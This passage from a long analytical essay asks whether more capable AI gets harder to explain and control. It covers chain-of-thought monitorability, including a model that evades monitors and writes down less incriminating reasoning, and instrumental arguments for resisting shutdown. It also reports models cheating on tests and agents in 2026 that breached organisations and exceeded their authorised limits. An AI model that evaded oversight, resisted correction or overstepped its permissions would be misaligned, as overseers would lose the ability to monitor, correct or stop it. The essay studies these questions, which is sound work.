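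Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that language models have a similar problem. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that autoencoders needed more features to reach the same error on larger models when the number of active features stayed the same. The error also fell more slowly on larger models as the researchers added features. Explaining a larger model equally well therefore takes more resources, but the result doesn't suggest a size at which it becomes impossible.

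Design can change the trade-off between how capable a model is and how easy it is to explain. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero, so that each unit affected only a few others. They could then trace how a model did simple tasks through a small number of connections. Removing more connections made a model easier to explain but less capable. Making the model larger, though, could increase its capability without making it harder to explain. The team couldn't keep models this easy to explain beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

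### What a chain of thought reveals

A chain of thought is a model's working written in ordinary language, so it looks like an explanation of the answer. It is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which the written working didn't match the process. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum in one part of the network and working out its last digit in another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

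In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. If a model gives the same answer either way, the reasoning may not have affected it. Among models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the answers depended most on the reasoning at 13 billion. On most tasks they depended on it less in larger models, which suggested that the written reasoning of larger models is a less faithful account of how they reach their answers.

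But this test partly measures ability. A strong model can answer an easy question without written reasoning, so removing the reasoning won't change its answer, even if the reasoning was faithful. Oliver Bentham and colleagues reproduced the pattern in other models in 2024. After they corrected for the models' preference for particular answer choices, the measure was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74), so they doubted that it measured faithfulness at all.

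Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a better test in 2025. They put hints in the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both figures are low, but they are higher than those for earlier models from the same companies that didn't reason at length. A change in training had made the more capable models somewhat more faithful.

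A chain of thought can be useful for safety without being completely faithful, as long as an observer who reads it can detect something specific, such as cheating on a test. How well an observer can do this is called its monitorability. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in December 2025 that most leading models were fairly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought generally revealed more. Reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had reduced monitorability little. However, when a small model reasoned for long enough to match a larger model's ability, its chain of thought was more monitorable than the larger model's, probably because a larger network can do more reasoning between one written word and the next.

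The trend at OpenAI turned downward in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection in tests where researchers told it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the full safety document, which calls the decrease "substantial" and says that it appeared at most output lengths. Shorter answers therefore can't fully explain it. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. According to Forkast, it scored 60.9% on a measure of this ability, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

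OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of a hidden code in the text. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that revealed less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

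Astra's design may also have contributed to the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. The safety experts Fortune spoke to didn't necessarily think this had made Astra harder to monitor, but they worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. The evidence for Astra's decline is therefore one comparison between two models that differ in design and training as well as ability. If the design is responsible, developers could choose a more readable one, though it might perform less well.

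### Can explanation catch up?

On most of these measures, more capable models are harder to explain with the same tools. The evidence is fairly good for vision networks, more limited for features in language models, and mixed for chains of thought, which at first became more revealing and then less. But the tools are also improving, partly with the models' help.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2. They scored each explanation by using it to predict the unit's activity on new text and comparing the prediction with the real activity. This lets people test an explanation without trusting the model that wrote it. More capable models wrote better explanations, but only about 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

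Models can also help people read arguments. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, readers using AI models had found problems in it. Finding a mistake is easier than explaining why a proof works, but the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to become better than people at explaining too. In the HeadTopics interviews, he says language models already patiently explain things he doesn't know. If he is right, people could understand much more of what AI discovers, although a system that explains its own decisions could still give a false account of them.

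Capable systems could also be easier to explain if they use human-like concepts. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network had learned many concepts that human players use, such as threats and king safety, although it had never seen a human game. In 2019, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and a founder of Anthropic, suggested that models might become harder, then easier, then harder again to interpret as they improve. Simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat better ones are harder because their concepts are confused. Strong models might be easier again because they use clear concepts that people share, while superhuman ones might be harder because they use concepts that people lack.

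The vision results don't show the rise Olah hoped for, and the best-controlled comparisons with brains give little evidence that larger language models represent things more as people do. AlphaZero may be easier to explain than most systems, because chess has fixed rules and players have spent centuries naming its patterns. Researchers have made progress in explaining AI systems, but more slowly than the systems have gained abilities. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the unexplained share of what AI systems do is growing. The stronger claim, that much of it is unexplainable for practical purposes, remains unproven.

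## Whether more capable systems become harder to control

People can control things they can't fully explain, as riders control horses. Control over an AI system consists of four abilities: to *direct* it to do what people ask, *predict* roughly what it will do, *correct* its behaviour after a mistake, and *stop* it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an operator may be able to switch off a program whose next move nobody can predict.

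Control also differs from alignment. Alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on controllability, says that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is about whether people can still direct the system when that default turns out to be unsafe. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, add that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that safety measures may control a system that isn't aligned.

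People can lose control of AI even if no system misbehaves. Suppose a hospital has let AI plan every shift for ten years, and nobody on the staff can still do it by hand. The managers can switch the system off, but doing so would seriously disrupt the hospital. *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system works against the people overseeing it.

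### Four ways to obey

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
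| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs a workout |

Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both complete safety and complete control over AI. In his account, a system that obeys orders literally is dangerous, delegating decisions leaves the machine in charge, and the two kinds of control in between sacrifice some safety and some control. He expects systems to have more autonomy as they become more capable, and people to have less control as that autonomy grows. He draws this as a pair of curves but gives no measurements for them.

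He also offers a short proof that explicit control can't be complete. If someone orders a machine to "Disobey!", it breaks the order whether it obeys or not. The proof is correct, but it is about contradictory orders, which no human employee could follow either. The machine could ask what the person meant without losing anything of value.

Yampolskiy's claim about the trend is more important, but it assumes that capability and autonomy always rise together. A system that only writes proofs for people to check could outdo every mathematician and still have almost no autonomy. Companies give capable systems more autonomy because supervision is expensive, so competition could produce the trend he expects, but it isn't inevitable. Capability can also make a system easier to direct. A self-driving car has to understand a good deal about people to do better than obey them literally, and its designers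 can let it interpret ordinary requests while having it obey the emergency button literally.

Yampolskiy sets a very high standard because he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake. Small risks do add up, and a 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to almost 10% over a century. But if safety improvements halved the risk every year, the total would never exceed 0.2%. Partial control can therefore be very valuable if it keeps improving.

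### The impossibility argument

A stronger argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could write a program that contains a copy of the checker, uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

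Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, use this result to show that no checker can detect every harmful program:

1. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would ever harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
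3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether T stops.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so it can't exist.

For instance, T could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it found one. In 167 years, nobody has been able to determine whether such a search would end, and therefore whether the harmful step would ever happen.

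Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general method can tell whether two programs always give the same answers. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general test could recognise superintelligence either.

The proof rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program, but not one that leaves some undecided. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for some programs, although it must fail on infinitely many. An operator could run only the programs that a checker has proved safe. This would block some harmless programs, but it wouldn't let a harmful one through if the definition of harm was right.

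People can sometimes settle particular cases of such questions even though the general problem is unsolvable. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very simple computing machines that have only five internal states, and the contest to find the one that runs longest before it stops. In 2016 the record was 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 other machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled every remaining case and proved that the record can't be beaten.

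Developers also choose which programs to build. Formal verification means proving that a particular program meets an exact specification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence would need a general programming language and would take the whole state of the world as its input. They are right about how hard the proof would be. But Klein's team also wrote seL4 in a general programming language, and they could verify it because they designed it to be verified.

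Training sets the billions of numbers in today's large networks, and developers have no specification for what those numbers should do. The main obstacles to proving such a network safe are its size and the lack of an exact definition of harm. The halting problem matters less, because a standard network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and then stops. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that certain small networks, with 300 units each, would never give some kinds of bad advice to aircraft trying to avoid collisions. Nobody can do the same for a leading language model, and "never harm anyone" is far harder to define exactly than a rule about two aircraft.

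The impossibility argument therefore rules out building a system first and relying on a universal test afterwards, but it doesn't show that advanced AI must be uncontrollable. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to design the system so that a proof is possible, and may have to give up some performance to do so.

### Controlling something more capable

Another argument is that a system more capable than people would be harder to control because they couldn't foresee everything it would do. Similarly, an amateur who could foresee every move of a chess champion could play like a champion. Yampolskiy collects several statements of this view, including a comparison with tigers, which people control by being smarter rather than stronger.

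He supports it with two results from control theory. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator also needs a wide enough range of responses. Suppose 100 disturbances can occur, and each would lead to a different outcome if the regulator responded to all of them the same way. A regulator with only 10 responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 10.

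However, a regulator needs to model only what affects the result it regulates. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules. An off switch also breaks the assumption in Ashby's law, because it leads to the same outcome whatever the machine was doing. A person who can't predict a machine can still control it by switching it off, if they notice the problem in time and the machine doesn't prevent the shutdown.

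Institutions direct experts whose jobs they couldn't do themselves. Hospital boards employ surgeons, and parliaments command generals. They judge results, much as an amateur who can't predict a champion's moves can still easily see who won the game. They also hire other experts to check the work and dismiss people who break the rules.

These methods only partly carry over to AI. A board can ask a second surgeon for an opinion, but copies of one AI model may share the same blind spot. Surgeons want to keep their licences and stay out of prison, while an AI system has no such motives unless training gives it some. Results can also take years to appear. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that people design AI systems and so can choose the systems' goals, which a hospital board cannot do with surgeons. How much this helps depends on how reliably training produces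 the goals developers choose.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

LeCun thinks people who fear losing control of AI confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his argument that the smartest people don't usually end up in charge. He sees the urge to dominate as a separate drive that varies from person to person, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and lack it completely.

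The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without any such drive. According to the theory of instrumental goals, a system that pursues almost any goal has reasons to keep running, gain resources and prevent interference, because all of these help it succeed. Suppose a system has to finish a month-long project, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If finishing is all that counts, the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it doesn't enjoy power or fear death, because doing so raises its maximum chance of success from 80% to 100%.

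The reply is correct about a system whose only goal is to finish its task, but developers can try to build a different kind. In the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2016, a machine is unsure what people want. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets people stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it has an incentive to leave the switch alone. This incentive disappears if the machine is certain that its plan is good, and it weakens if people often make the wrong decision.

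Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun also asks for systems that are controllable by design rather than by fine-tuning, the additional training that developers give language models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects built-in guardrails to make serious harm extremely unlikely and compares the task to making aircraft safe. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't cover a failure too large to learn from, because aircraft became safe over decades as engineers studied one crash after another.

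Neither LeCun nor his critics think that intelligence alone creates a wish to rule. They disagree about whether capable AI systems will pursue goals consistently enough, and for long enough, for instrumental reasoning to apply, which researchers have begun to test.

### Whether larger models have firmer preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot" and another was that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The researchers put each pair to the model in both orders, many times, and then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value each outcome. In their formula, a model prefers x to y with probability

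P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The choices of more capable models fitted this formula better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

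Mazeika and colleagues studied how open models are to changes in their preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and examined how the model ranked those futures. Their corrigibility score is the correlation between the size of a reversal and how much the model values it. Larger models scored lower, meaning they were more opposed to changes in their strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this doesn't show present-day models resisting such changes. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

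The falling score is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. If a small model's choices are mostly noise, its score should be near zero, so the score may fall partly because preferences become more consistent as models grow. A model that strongly prefers peace to war also *should* dislike the prospect of preferring war. A low score is dangerous when the model's values are bad or when it acts to protect them.

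Two studies from June 2026 question how much these preferences mean. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, and counted how often the model's preference never fell as the versions improved:

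| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Three models from one company also can't establish a general trend. Still, the result shows that a formula can fit a model's choices well without predicting its preferences when the options change slightly.

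*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences motivate the models. Fitted utilities predicted about 94% of new choices by seven models, which confirmed the earlier finding. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly valued one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models did have room to improve, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make an effort.

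The models did, however, produce worse work when success would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites research that links models' preferences to the advice they give and the requests they refuse. Larger models seem to give more consistent answers about what they prefer, but there is little evidence so far that they work towards those preferences the way a person works towards a goal.

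Researchers also disagree about whether consistency is desirable. Mazeika and colleagues worry that a system with firm and unwanted values might defend them. Ajayi and colleagues want more consistency because nobody can trust a system whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in the next. Consistent values make a system easier to predict but may make it harder to correct.

### Wrong goals or a hot mess

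Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the failures themselves. A model might fail because it consistently pursues something its developers didn't intend, or because it does something different each time. To separate these, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has only bias, while one that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has only variance. If the target is 0 and a model answers 5 and 1 equally often, its average answer is 3, so bias² is 9, variance is 4, and the average squared error is their sum, 13. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which in this example is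 4/13, or about 31%.

They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models usually answered each one at least 30 times. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain this pattern. When the team compared attempts at the same question, the long ones were about as accurate as the short ones but more incoherent.

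Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

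Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An incoherent system would be hard to predict, but it would have no lasting plan to resist being corrected or stopped. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone.

Critics object to measuring incoherence as variance's share of total error. A forum post by RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Incoherence can also rise while bias and variance both fall. If bias² drops from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, the model becomes far more reliable, but its incoherence rises from 50%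 to 75%. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies.

The choice of tasks limits the conclusion even more. Exam questions have right answers, and developers trained the models to give them, so a wrong goal had little chance to appear. RobertM notes that the study practically excludes by assumption any system that behaves well under testing while hiding other aims. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that where developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake could become the main source of error as models become more capable and other errors shrink.

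A partly incoherent system could also be dangerous if it is capable enough. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an agent with an ability of 100 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective ability of 80, while one with an ability of 1,000 that applies only 20% has an effective ability of 200.

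### The incidents of 2026

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and cheating for reward. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They found some evidence for most of the properties, but the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025.

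In 2026, failures affected real organisations. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July, and that it had discovered their role about a week later. Anadolu Agency reported that same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. After a further incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

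OpenAI didn't predict the July attack and was slow to recognise it, and GPT-6.1 Astra was hard to direct. But OpenAI was able to pause training and hold back a product, so people could still stop the systems, at least once they knew about the problem. The setbacks didn't delay development for long, since ARC Prize listed scores for a later model, GPT-6.2, by 20 November.

Developers are also trying to improve control. Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment research uses AI to do some of the research on making AI behave as intended. If AI speeds up AI development, it could speed up this research too. But a program can't verify that a model will behave well in every future situation, as it can verify a proof, so people may find it hard to tell good results from bad ones.

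Incidents can become more common even if each system is no harder to control. The number of incidents is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate per task. If companies give AI agents ten times as many tasks and the failure rate halves, incidents still rise fivefold. The same failure rate can do more harm with agents than with chatbots, because an agent connected to the internet can act by itself, while a chatbot's bad suggestion needs a person to act on it. Closer monitoring may also reveal incidents that people would once have missed.

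Failure rates would help distinguish between these explanations, but the available rates conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently in METR's tests, which suggests that control was getting worse. Astra received fewer flags in OpenAI's simulation, which suggests the opposite, if the flags can be trusted. The two tests also measured different kinds of misbehaviour. A fairer test would give successive models the same tasks and permissions, and check what they did, not only what they wrote about it.

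A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean people have more control, because each failure may do more damage. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage per task is five times as high. Developers partly determine how much damage a failure can do, because they choose a model's permissions and don't have to give a more capable model more of them.
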